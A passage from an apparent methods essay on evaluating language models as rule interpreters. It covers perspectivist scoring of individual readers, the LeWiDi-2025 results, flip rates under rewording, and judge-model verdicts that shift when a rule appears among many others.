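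Reporting contested and settled items separately also helps prevent a misleading comparison with people. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement on language-inference items with Krippendorff's alpha. Over one whole dataset, alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the majority answers of Claude 3 Sonnet and those of people, which made the model seem as good as another person. On the items where people agreed least, alpha was 0.04 between people and 0.37 between the model and the human majority. On the items where all the people agreed, the values were 1.00 and 0.83.

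Elangovan and colleagues explain that a model can look good on contested items without doing anything useful. If only two verdicts are possible and two people disagree, a verdict picked at random must match one of them, so it cannot agree with people less than they agree with each other. Their comparison somewhat disadvantages the model on items chosen for unanimity, because human agreement on those items is 1.00 by definition, while a new group of people would sometimes have dissented. Here too, the evaluator can use one half of the panel to choose the items and the other half to measure human agreement on them.

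## Scoring predictions of individual readers

A model can predict the split on an item exactly and still fail to predict which readers will give which verdict. Suppose 18 of the 30 readers of the invented robot item are text-first readers, who decide mainly by a rule's wording, and the other 12 are purpose-first readers, who decide mainly by its aim. The text-first readers all answer "violated" because they think the robot counts as a vehicle, while the purpose-first readers all answer "not violated" because they think it does no harm to the park.

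Now suppose a model predicts each reader's verdict, and predicts "violated" for all 12 purpose-first readers but only 6 of the 18 text-first readers. Its total of 18 "violated" verdicts matches the readers' distribution exactly, but it is wrong about 24 of the 30 readers. Anyone who used it to find out how a strict official would apply the rule would probably get the wrong answer.

Perspectivist scoring catches this mistake because it compares the model's predictions with what each reader, or each kind of reader, said. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "data perspectivism" for the wider idea of keeping data labelers' individual opinions instead of replacing them with a majority vote.

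### Measures for individual predictions

Write t for a reader's verdict and p for the model's prediction of it, with 1 for "violated" and 0 for "not violated". If a readers judged the item, then

error rate = Σ |t − p| / a,

where the sum runs over the readers. Each difference is 0 or 1, so this is simply the share of readers the model got wrong, which is 24/30 = 0.80 in the example. The average error rate is the mean over all the items in a test.

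A low error rate guarantees an accurate predicted distribution, because each mistake changes the predicted number of "violated" verdicts by only one. But a model with a high error rate can also predict the distribution accurately, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The model in the example made 12 mistakes in each direction.

A model that predicts the majority verdict for every reader has an error rate of 0.40 on the robot item. A model that predicts the correct split but assigns the 18 "violated" verdicts to readers at random has an expected error rate of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Ignoring the minority therefore gives a lower expected error rate than guessing who belongs to it, and a model needs some information about the readers to do better than 0.40.

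When readers answer on a scale, a near miss should cost less than a large one. The normalised absolute distance divides each difference by the range of the scale, s:

normalised absolute distance = Σ |t − p| / (a × s).

Suppose readers of the invented dog item answer from 1 ("clearly allowed") to 4 ("clearly violated"), so s is 3. If a reader answers 3, the penalty is 1/3 for a prediction of 4 and 2/3 for a prediction of 1.

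Neither measure accounts for the model's confidence. A model that is 60% sure a reader will answer "violated" gets the same score as one that is 90% sure. To distinguish them, an evaluator can ask for probabilities and compute the soft Brier score for each reader. If the reader answers "violated", the 60% prediction scores 0.32 and the 90% prediction scores 0.02. If the reader answers "not violated", the scores are 0.72 and 1.62.

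### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports on the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition, which scored both kinds of prediction on the same data. Teams predicted the distribution of answers to each item in one task and each annotator's answer in the other. Fifteen teams took part, though not all entered both.

In the four datasets, readers judge how sarcastic a reply is, whether a social media reply is ironic (in nine languages), how closely one question paraphrases another, and whether one sentence follows from another (VariErr). The table gives errors on the individual task as normalised absolute distances for sarcasm and paraphrase, and as error rates for irony and inference.

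| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 1 to 6 | yes or no | −5 to 5 | one or more of three labels |
| Items | 7,036 | 18,778 | 500 | 500 |
| Annotators | 872 | 506 | 4 | 4 |
| Opt-ICL (1st overall) | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa (2nd) | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (3rd) | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
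| Random answers | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

The organisers ranked the teams on each dataset, counted scores as ties when the difference was not statistically significant, and averaged the ranks. The same three teams led both tasks in the same order. A baseline that gave everyone the most common answer came fifth on the individual task, ahead of two of the six teams that submitted predictions for all four datasets.

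Of the four datasets, the irony one is closest in format to a rule-interpretation item, because it has two possible answers and hundreds of annotators. Opt-ICL's error rate on it was 0.289, against 0.316 for the baseline, so it made only 27 more correct predictions per thousand. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard. The gains were much larger on the paraphrase and inference datasets, but each of these had only 50 test items and only four annotators, with many answers from each annotator for the systems to learn from.

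All three leading teams built their predicted distributions from their predictions of individual annotators. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system. For each annotator and item, the team gave a language model as many of the annotator's earlier answers as would fit into a short prompt, with averages ranging from 16 for irony to 35 for paraphrase. They then took the model's probability for each possible answer. To predict the distribution, they averaged these probabilities over the annotators who had judged the item, with an adjustment on two of the datasets. For example, if the model gives three annotators probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of answering "violated", the predicted share of "violated" answers is 0.6 before any adjustment.

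Understanding individual annotators may help to predict the whole group, and the organisers take the leading teams' success as a sign that it does, but it isn't necessary. One team tied for first place on the distribution of irony judgments without using any information about the annotators, and another tied for first on inference by analysing explanations that a language model had generated for each label.

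Sorensen and Choi also tested which information about an annotator mattered. When they gave the model only one earlier answer, its error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrase and from 0.289 to 0.305 on irony. Leaving out demographic details, such as age and gender, changed the error by at most 0.006 on any dataset. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions, and twinhter found personal details most useful on the datasets with few annotators. When there are only four annotators, however, an age and a nationality may be enough to identify the person, so better predictions don't show that people of the same age or nationality interpret things alike.

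Past answers can also help merely by revealing an annotator's personal habits. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave models ten earlier answers from each annotator and found that the models reproduced such habits well. One annotator in the paraphrase data often chose 0 where colleagues chose a negative number, and the models reproduced this for that annotator only. The models were worse at predicting when annotators would disagree. In one irony item, someone reminisces about old Indian coins that could once pay for a day's living, and another user replies "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found the reply ironic, but it looks like a plain question, and the models often predicted that everyone would agree on items of this kind.

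A reader who answers "violated" to nearly everything is similarly easy to predict without any understanding of the rules. Evaluators should therefore also score a guess that always gives each reader's most common verdict. A model that beats the overall-majority guess but not this one may have learned which readers are strict, but not how any of them interprets a rule. If the prompt includes readers' written explanations, as it did for some of the leading systems, these should come from other items, because a reader's explanation of the verdict being predicted would reveal it.

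Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in its training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict a new reader. The competition also had no dataset in which annotators had to apply a written rule.

### Which differences between readers matter for rules

An evaluator most wants to predict how a reader handles a conflict between a rule's wording and its aim. The evaluator could group readers by profession, since Hannikainen's experiments found that lawyers set their moral opinions aside more than lay people do, but profession is only an indirect sign of how a reader handles such conflicts.

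Struchiner and colleagues measured the influence of a rule's wording and purpose in four studies of mostly Brazilian volunteers. In one study, 200 people each judged one case under each of four rules. The rules banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The researchers varied whether the conduct broke the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The shares below are estimates for all four rules together.

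| What the conduct went against | Example under "no shoes in the house", a rule meant to keep the floor clean | Answered "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Wording only | Brand new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Wording mattered more than purpose. The pattern was the same among the roughly half of the volunteers who had legal training.

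The park rule was the one exception. Its wording-only case involved a toy car, which most people apparently did not consider a vehicle. When asked whether the case broke the rule's wording, people gave an average answer of 2.53 on a scale from 1 ("clearly not") to 7 ("clearly yes"). The same could happen with the delivery robot. A text-first reader who doesn't think the robot is a vehicle will answer "not violated", so knowing that a reader is text-first is not enough to predict their answer to an open-texture item.

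Another of the studies used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message when the law bans sending text messages while driving. Different people judged whether each case broke the rule, whether it broke the wording, and whether the person deserved moral blame. Across the cases, judgments about the rule correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with wording (0.55). Wording may therefore have a smaller advantage on contested items than it does in the table.

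The form of the questions also affected how much weight people gave to wording. In the final study, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When they were not also asked whether the person was to blame, the average rating was 3.46 for cases that violated only the rule's wording and 3.54 for cases that violated only its purpose. When they were asked, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. Asking only some readers a separate question about whether to let the robot in may therefore make them look more text-first than the rest.

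The time people have to answer also affects their judgments. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Violating the rule's wording raised the share of people who said the rule was broken by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Violating its purpose raised that share by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group. Whether a reader is text-first therefore depends partly on circumstances.

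Struchiner and colleagues did not sort their readers into types. The 62% in the table is equally consistent with 62% of readers being text-first and with every reader following the wording in 62% of the cases where it conflicts with the rule's purpose. To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator needs several verdicts from each reader on such cases. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, each of the 115 participants judged 16 cases, covering four rules in each of the table's four combinations, so each participant gave eight verdicts on cases where wording and purpose conflicted.

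For the invented dog item, this distinction probably matters less than how heavy each reader thinks a dog must be to count as "large". The reader's verdicts on lighter and heavier dogs would be a better basis for predicting their answer.

### Scoring by stated approach

A simpler alternative to predicting every reader is to tell the model which approach to take. The model applies the rule once as a text-first reader and once as a purpose-first reader, and the evaluator compares each answer with the answers of readers who take that approach. He and colleagues also gave models interpretive strategies, but compared the models' verdicts with each other, not with people's.

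The evaluator first sorts the readers, using items that will not appear in the test. Good sorting items, such as the brand new shoes, have clear wording and a stated purpose that supports the opposite verdict. Readers who follow the wording in most of these items are text-first, those who follow the purpose in most of them are purpose-first, and the rest form a mixed group. Sorting readers by their verdicts on the robot would be circular, because anyone who answered "violated" would count as text-first and the model could easily predict the verdict from that label.

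The evaluator then gives the model each test item in two separate conversations, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. One prompt might read, "You decide mainly by what a rule's words ordinarily mean, even if the result seems pointless." The other might read, "You decide mainly by what a rule is meant to achieve, even if its words suggest otherwise." The word "mainly" matters because real text-first readers do not ignore purpose altogether. The evaluator can ask for a verdict or for the share of readers of the type described in the prompt who would answer "violated".

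Suppose, more realistically than before, that 15 of the 18 text-first readers and 3 of the 12 purpose-first readers answer "violated" on the robot item. Two models predict these shares:

| | Text-first readers | Purpose-first readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 83% | 25% | 60% |
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both models predict the overall split perfectly, but model B doesn't predict what the readers disagree about. Its average distance from the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.28, compared with 0.04 for model A.

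A model that gives single verdicts instead of shares does best by answering "violated" for the text-first readers and "not violated" for the purpose-first ones. That is wrong for 6 of the 30 readers, an error rate of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the overall majority verdict. Knowing each reader's approach therefore halves the error, and the rest comes from readers who share an approach but still disagree.

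Splitting the panel also raises the noise floor, to about 0.07 for the 18 text-first readers and about 0.10 for the 12 purpose-first readers, so model A's low distance on a single item is partly luck. With 100 readers divided in the same proportions, the floors would be about 0.04 and 0.05. An evaluator who plans to score by approach should recruit enough readers for the smaller group.

Stating the approach also separates a model's skill from its preferences. A model that always favours purpose when no approach is stated may still be able to apply a rule by its wording, but a plain question would not show this. Nunes and colleagues' results suggest that a plain question also shows little of the variety among readers. For four recent models, the typical correlation between the model's average judgments and people's was 0.91. But in an experiment with four older models, the typical spread of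 repeated answers to the same case was between 0.57 and 0.70 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.16 points among people, even though the researchers had set each model's temperature to bring its spread as close as possible to the human one. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models.

A model may caricature the approach it has to take, for example by assuming a text-first reader would fine an ambulance crew. One way to check is to replace the description with text-first readers' typical verdicts on the sorting items and see whether the predictions improve. Sorensen and Choi's results give some reason to expect an improvement, although they compared past answers with demographic details rather than with a description of how someone reads rules.

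### Objections

Evaluators may rarely have enough judgments from each reader. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) argues that modelling individuals requires many labels from many people, as well as information about them. Having few judgments is a serious problem when scoring a model on one particular reader. If a model's true error rate for a reader is 0.30, an estimate from ten judgments has a standard error of 0.14. The average over many readers is much more stable, as is a score for a whole group.

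Sorting readers into groups also takes few judgments. Suppose a text-first reader follows the wording in 80% of the cases where it conflicts with the purpose. An evaluator who goes by the majority of the reader's verdicts will misclassify this reader 20% of the time with one sorting item, 10% with three, and 3% with seven.

Some evidence also suggests that predictions are not much worse for people who have given fewer judgments. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found no significant relationship between the share of texts an annotator had skipped and the size of the prediction error. However, they did not test the effect of removing answers, and they did not use chatbots to make the predictions. Sorensen and Choi did vary the number of earlier answers, and predictions were clearly worse when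 they reduced it to one.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that the algorithms predicted dissenters less well. They scored each annotator by how often others disagreed with them about the same text. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the squared error was higher by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale. Some of this is expected, because an algorithm that leans towards the average answer will do worse for people far from the average. For example, always answering "violated" on the robot item is right for all 18 readers in the majority and wrong for all 12 in the minority. An average error rate hides this difference, so an evaluator should also report the error for readers who are often in the minority.

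Predicting people's verdicts from their group may also encourage stereotypes. If 80% of lawyers would answer "violated", a model that predicts "violated" for every lawyer treats them all as alike and is wrong about one in five. Partly for this reason, Lowmanstone and colleagues avoided demographic data and relied on how annotators had behaved. Grouping readers by their approach to rules follows the same principle and uses a difference directly relevant to the verdict, but it can still produce a stereotype of the text-first reader. The evaluator can test for this by asking the model what share of a group would give each verdict. If the model predicts that 100% of text-first readers would answer "violated" when the true figure is 83%, it exaggerates how much they agree.

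The hardest objection to perspectivist scoring is that it counts careless answers as points of view. If a reader clicked on answers at random, a model gets credit for guessing them. LeWiDi-2025 is open to this objection because it used VariErr's first-round labels, which still contain the annotators' errors, so a system improved its score when it correctly predicted an error. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the creators of their datasets to have excluded invalid answers, so some of their dissenters may not have been paying attention.

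Removing misreadings before scoring deals with much of this. For the rest, the evaluator can ask the same readers again and use their answers to estimate the lowest error rate any model could achieve. If a reader answers "violated" with probability p each time, even a perfect model will be wrong at a rate equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. This error rate is always between half the reader's switching rate and the full switching rate, which is the probability that two of the reader's answers differ, 2p(1 − p). If 18% of verdicts change the second time, the lowest error rate any model can be expected to reach is between 9% and 18%. This limit plays the same role for individual predictions as the noise floor does for distributions.

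Repeating the questions does not identify readers who are consistently mistaken, and people dispute which readers are mistaken about rules. Struchiner and colleagues consider two explanations of why purpose affects people's verdicts. Purpose may be part of what people mean by a rule, or people may have a purely textual idea of a rule but apply it differently because they are reluctant to blame someone. If the second explanation is right, some purpose-first verdicts are errors rather than a perspective. Struchiner and colleagues say their results fit both explanations. An evaluator can score purpose-first readers separately without choosing between them, but removing those readers' verdicts as mistakes would assume the second.

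## Testing whether verdicts survive rewording and changed context

A consistency test compares a model's verdicts with each other, whereas all the scores so far compare its answers with people's. The evaluator changes something that should make no difference, such as the phrasing of the question, and checks whether the verdict stays the same.

This test works on contested items because it doesn't depend on which verdict is better. A reader who thinks the invented delivery robot violates the rule will answer yes to both "Does the robot violate the rule?" and "Is the robot breaking the rule?", and a reader who thinks it doesn't will answer no to both. If a model answers yes to one and no to the other, something besides the rule and the case has affected its verdict. A company that wants its robots in the park could exploit this by trying one phrasing after another until a model answers "not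 violated". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) call this "prompt shopping" in *Prompting from the bench*.

Inconsistency is also most likely on contested items, since undecided people sometimes change their answers too. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item nearly every time the prompt template or category order changed. An evaluator should therefore report consistency separately for contested and settled items.

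### Writing paraphrases that keep the meaning

An evaluator can reword the rule, the case, the question or the list of answers, but should change only one at a time to see which affects the verdict. The disputed term has to stay the same. "No motor vehicles in the park" is not a paraphrase of "No vehicles in the park", because a horse-drawn cart violates only the second rule. Even replacing "large" with "big" is risky, since readers may have a slightly different weight in mind for a big dog than for a large one.

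Two logically equivalent wordings can mean different things to readers. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose option B in 4.3% of their answers when the description emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation. People might also vote differently after reading the two descriptions.

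It therefore makes sense to have people check the paraphrases. A quick check is to show a few readers both wordings and ask whether any case could violate one but not the other. A stricter check is to give each wording to a separate group and compare the groups' verdicts. This takes many readers, because two groups of 30 from a population that splits 60 to 40 will differ by chance by about 10 percentage points on average. With 200 readers in each group, the average difference is about 4 points. If a rewording clearly changes people's verdicts, the evaluator should discard it or compare the change in the model's verdicts with the change in people's.

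Some paraphrases should reverse the question, asking "Does the robot comply with the rule?" instead of whether it violates the rule. A model that tends to say yes will then contradict itself, but it would look strict if asked only the original question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs of positive and negated prompts to study how framing skews the verdicts of judge models.

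The evaluator also needs a reliable way to read the answers. A program that looks only for the letter A or B may miss the verdict in "The park would have to turn it away." *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring of this kind. The study used 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o and had a judge model read the answers, because simpler methods often fail when an answer has an unexpected format. It is best to count uninterpretable answers separately, not as changed verdicts.

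### Majority share, flip rate and chance

Suppose a model answers n wordings of an item and k of its answers are "violated". The simplest measure of consistency is the share of the wordings that produce its more common verdict:

majority share = max(k, n − k) / n.

Random answers score surprisingly well on this measure. If a model flips a coin for each of nine wordings, there are 512 equally likely sequences of verdicts. Of these, 252 divide 5 to 4, 168 divide 6 to 3, 72 divide 7 to 2, 18 divide 8 to 1, and 2 are unanimous. The average majority share is therefore

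(5 × 252 + 6 × 168 + 7 × 72 + 8 × 18 + 9 × 2) / (9 × 512) ≈ 0.64.

A majority share of 0.64 sounds like moderate consistency, but here it means none at all. The chance level also depends on the number of wordings:

| Wordings | Average majority share of coin flips | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1 in 16 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 1 in 256 |
| 100 | 0.54 | practically none |

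The flip rate is easier to compare across tests. It is the share of all pairs of wordings that produce different verdicts:

flip rate = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)).

If eight of nine verdicts agree, the flip rate is 16/72, or 0.22. For coin flips it averages 0.5, however many wordings there are.

Neither measure shows whether the wording caused the flips, because a model may give different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 did this on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases, even at temperature 0, which should make their answers as predictable as possible. To separate the two causes, an evaluator has to ask the question several times in each wording.

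Write pᵢ for the probability that the model answers "violated" to wording i. The chance that an answer to wording i conflicts with an answer to wording j is pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). The chance that two answers to the same wording conflict, averaged over the two wordings, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Subtracting the latter from the former leaves

(pᵢ − pⱼ)².

Subtracting the model's ordinary variation from the flip rate leaves the squared difference between two wordings' probabilities of producing a given verdict, averaged over all pairs of wordings.

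Two hypothetical models answer nine wordings of the robot item. One gives "violated" a probability of 0.63 for every wording. The other gives it 0.9 for five wordings and 0.3 for the other four.

| | Same probability for every wording | Probability depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate between different wordings | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Flip rate when the same wording is repeated | 0.47 | 0.29 |
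| Effect of wording | 0 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who asked each wording only once could not tell these models apart. With many repetitions, the model in the left-hand column would give the same majority answer for every wording. The other model's majority answer would still depend on the wording, so repetition would not produce a stable verdict.

*JudgeSense* (2026) applies the same idea to 25 judge models and 880 items, comparing how often each judge agrees with itself across wordings and when nothing changes. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three. *JudgeSense* also warns against reading much into a small loss for a judge that rarely agrees with itself, because it has little agreement to lose.

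### Nine wordings of 138 insurance questions

Purushothama and colleagues tested how wording affects verdicts on items that closely resemble rule interpretation. Each of their 138 items gives a definition from an insurance policy and a loss it may or may not cover. In one, a car policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages a GPS device that was in the car. Brandon Waldon and colleagues wrote the items for an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each item received about 30 judgments on average.

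Purushothama and colleagues put each item to 15 models in nine wordings and took each verdict from the probabilities of the model's first token. The plain wording asked whether the policyholder "is covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether the policyholder is not covered, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder is or is not covered. The last two offered "covered" and "not covered" as options A and B, in either order.

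The nine verdicts agreed in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and an item. Coin flips would have produced about 8. But the models were not all answering at random, as the average majority shares of six of them show (calculated from the counts that Purushothama and colleagues report):

| Model | Average majority share | Items with nine equal verdicts | "Covered" in answer to the plain question |
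|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 5 | 77 of 138 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 3 | 0 of 138 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.75 | 0 | 131 of 138 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.71 | 0 | 59 of 138 |
| GPT-2 | 0.63 | 0 | 5 of 138 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.56 | 0 | 138 of 138 |
| Coin flips | 0.64 | about 0.5 | about 69 of 138 |

The 15 models average 0.68, barely above chance. GPT-4 did much better. At least eight of its nine verdicts agreed on 68 of the 138 items, whereas coin flips would agree that often on about five.

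The smallest Llama model scored below chance, probably because it nearly always gave the same answer to every question. Of the seven wordings that ask for yes or no, "yes" means "covered" in four and "not covered" in three. A model that always says yes and always picks option A therefore says "covered" five times and "not covered" four times, a majority share of 0.56. Without the reversed questions, a model that says yes to everything would look perfectly consistent.

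Some of the inconsistency comes from the grammar of the questions more than from the insurance issue. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find it hard to answer "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance". Four of the nine wordings accounted for 67% of the minority verdicts, and three of those four asked about disagreement, a negated statement or both. On the other five wordings, all the verdicts agreed 33% of the time, compared with about 6% for coin flips. The study did not give all nine wordings to people, so it does not show how often human readers would have contradicted themselves.

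Purushothama and colleagues fitted a straight line to test how closely a model's probability of "covered" tracks the share of people who gave that answer. They measured the fit with R², the fraction of the variation in the human shares that the line explains. The highest R² was 0.60, for GPT-4 with the plain question. The 70B Llama model reached 0.52 with the plain question, but with another wording, a higher probability of "covered" went with a smaller share of people giving that answer.

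GPT-4's probabilities were far too extreme to match the human shares, even though the line fits well. As GPT-4 goes from certain of "not covered" to certain of "covered", the human share of "covered" on the fitted line rises only from about 30% to a little over 80%. It would rise from 0% to 100% if the probabilities matched the shares.

Even with the cut-off that best fit the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the human majority on only 83% of the items. Always predicting "covered" would have been right on 61%. In one of the misses, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 85 percentage points higher than its probability for "not covered".

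### More paraphrases and newer models

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi used many more paraphrases on far fewer items. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, he generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that models' judgments were highly sensitive to phrasing. The scenarios came from an earlier article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, which argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts.

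Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi reports how widely the models' judgments spread but not how often the verdict changes. From his figures, they calculate these rates for GPT-4.1:

| Scenario | Paraphrases on which the verdict flips |
|---|---|
| Most stable | at most 1.8% |
| Next most stable | at most 3.0% |
| Middle | 2–9% |
| Two least stable | 28–52% and 31–47% |

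Arbel and Hoffman have an obvious interest in the answer, and their calculation is unpublished. If their figures are right, GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict in two or three of the scenarios but split almost evenly between verdicts in the other two, which helps explain how Choi's results can look both alarming and reassuring. An average over all five would describe none of them well. Five scenarios are also too few to show how common unstable ones are, and Arbel and Hoffman note that all five come from the most contested questions that appeal courts hear.

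The estimate of how often a verdict flips also depends on how the verdict is read from the model. Choi used both token probabilities and models' stated confidence. According to Arbel and Hoffman, the token probabilities for one scenario imply that the verdict flips at least 28% of the time, while the stated confidence implies at most 3.5%.

They also argue that people vary at least as much. On questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, while the three models that Choi tested were 20 to 24 points from it. But the human figure measures how much people differ from each other. It doesn't show whether one person would change their answer after reading a paraphrase, which we would need to know to compare people with a model that changes its answer.

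Newer models appear to be steadier. Schneider and Anastasopoulos state that leading models are less sensitive to framing, based partly on a 2026 conference paper by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. According to its title, reasoning models are steadier but do not always reach the verdict that most people favour. The results for GPT-4 and the small Llama models should therefore not be taken to describe current systems, but models still need to be compared with people.

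The stability of judge models' verdicts still needs testing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions of five judge models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Average kappa fell from about 0.9 to between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on what the models were judging. GPT-OSS-120B's kappa fell by only 0.04 when it judged whether answers to questions were correct, but by 0.74 when it judged whether dialogue was interesting. Kappa can be low even when most verdicts match, if nearly all of them are the same, so some of these drops may overstate the instability. Still, a model that is stable on one kind of judgment may not be on another, and none of these judgments involved applying a rule to an unforeseen case.

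### Rules among other rules

A verdict that survives rewording may still change when the same rule appears in a longer list. A park sign usually lists several rules, and the documents that AI developers write for their models contain dozens.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether verdicts change when a judge model sees other rules alongside the one it is applying. They used 500 chatbot conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged each conversation against one rule at a time and against all 57 at once. In one conversation, a user asks whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep, and the chatbot answers that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for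 a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer violated a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost always towards leniency.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often a verdict on a whole ruleset conflicts with the verdicts on its parts. They count "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. Since breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, a judge is consistent if

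verdict on the ruleset = highest verdict on any single rule.

The judges broke this equation in roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations with two randomly chosen rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of that growth may come from the number of rules alone. If a judge wrongly answers "violated" in 1% of its separate verdicts, at least one error will turn up 2% of the time with two rules but 44% of the time with 57 (1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44). A single error is enough to make the separate verdicts conflict with a correct "not violated" for the whole set. This does not affect the finding about leniency, which compares how often the judges found the same rule violated in the two settings. When the judges had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from what they had written. The verdicts on individual rules had therefore changed,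 and the judges had not simply lost track of a long list.

A verdict sometimes should change when the judge sees the other rules. Liao and colleagues point out that lawyers read a text as a whole and try to make its provisions compatible. Many of the largest shifts concerned style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational". A judge who sees only "Be warm" may fault a brief answer, and may reasonably excuse it after learning that the model also has to be concise. Liao and colleagues also found that all six judges were less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given. That shift is harder to defend, because a developer presumably would not want a list of style rules to weaken that rule.

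For the invented robot item, an evaluator could add two kinds of neighbouring rule. "No barbecues" has nothing to do with robots, so it should not change the verdict. "Delivery carts may use the main path before 9 a.m." is relevant because it suggests that the council considers delivery carts banned at other times. A reader who sees it may well decide that a robot arriving at noon violates the rule. To measure how much a neighbouring rule should matter, the evaluator can show one group of people the rule alone and another group the longer list. If the share answering "violated" rises from 60% to 75%, a model that predicts people's verdicts should shift by about as much. Liao and colleagues did not ask people, so it remains possible that human readers also become more lenient when they face 57 rules at once.

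Their attempts to make the judges more consistent had mixed results. Forcing a judge to go through the rules one by one helped three of the models and made two others worse. Training one judge to match the verdicts it gave when judging each rule separately worked better, and so did rewriting the ruleset. Liao and colleagues note that training the judge to match its full-ruleset verdicts instead would be equally valid, since consistency does not show which reading is right. Until that is settled, an evaluator should at least test each rule in the arrangement people will use.

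### What consistency misses

A program that prints "violated" for every item is perfectly consistent. Purushothama and colleagues call models that come close to this "stopped clocks". When asked the plain question, six of their 15 models each repeated one verdict on at least 127 of the 138 items, and three of those did so on all 138. In the table above, the two models closest to GPT-4 in majority share are both stopped clocks or nearly so.

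It is therefore odd to treat consistency as a judge's main qualification. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, report that their legal classifier, Arbitrus, was perfectly consistent in a small version of Choi's test, which they call "the defining test of judicial qualification". Even if a larger test by someone without a stake in the product confirmed this result, it would not show that Arbitrus responds to the facts that matter.

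A stable bias is harder to detect, because a model that favours insurers whatever the wording would pass every paraphrase test. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and appeared to favour governments and corporations more. Agreement between several models does not rule out such a bias, because they may all share it.

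Tests of relevant change alter a fact that ought to matter and check whether the verdict changes. They detect verdicts that stay the same whatever the facts, as well as some biases.

### Dogs of increasing weight

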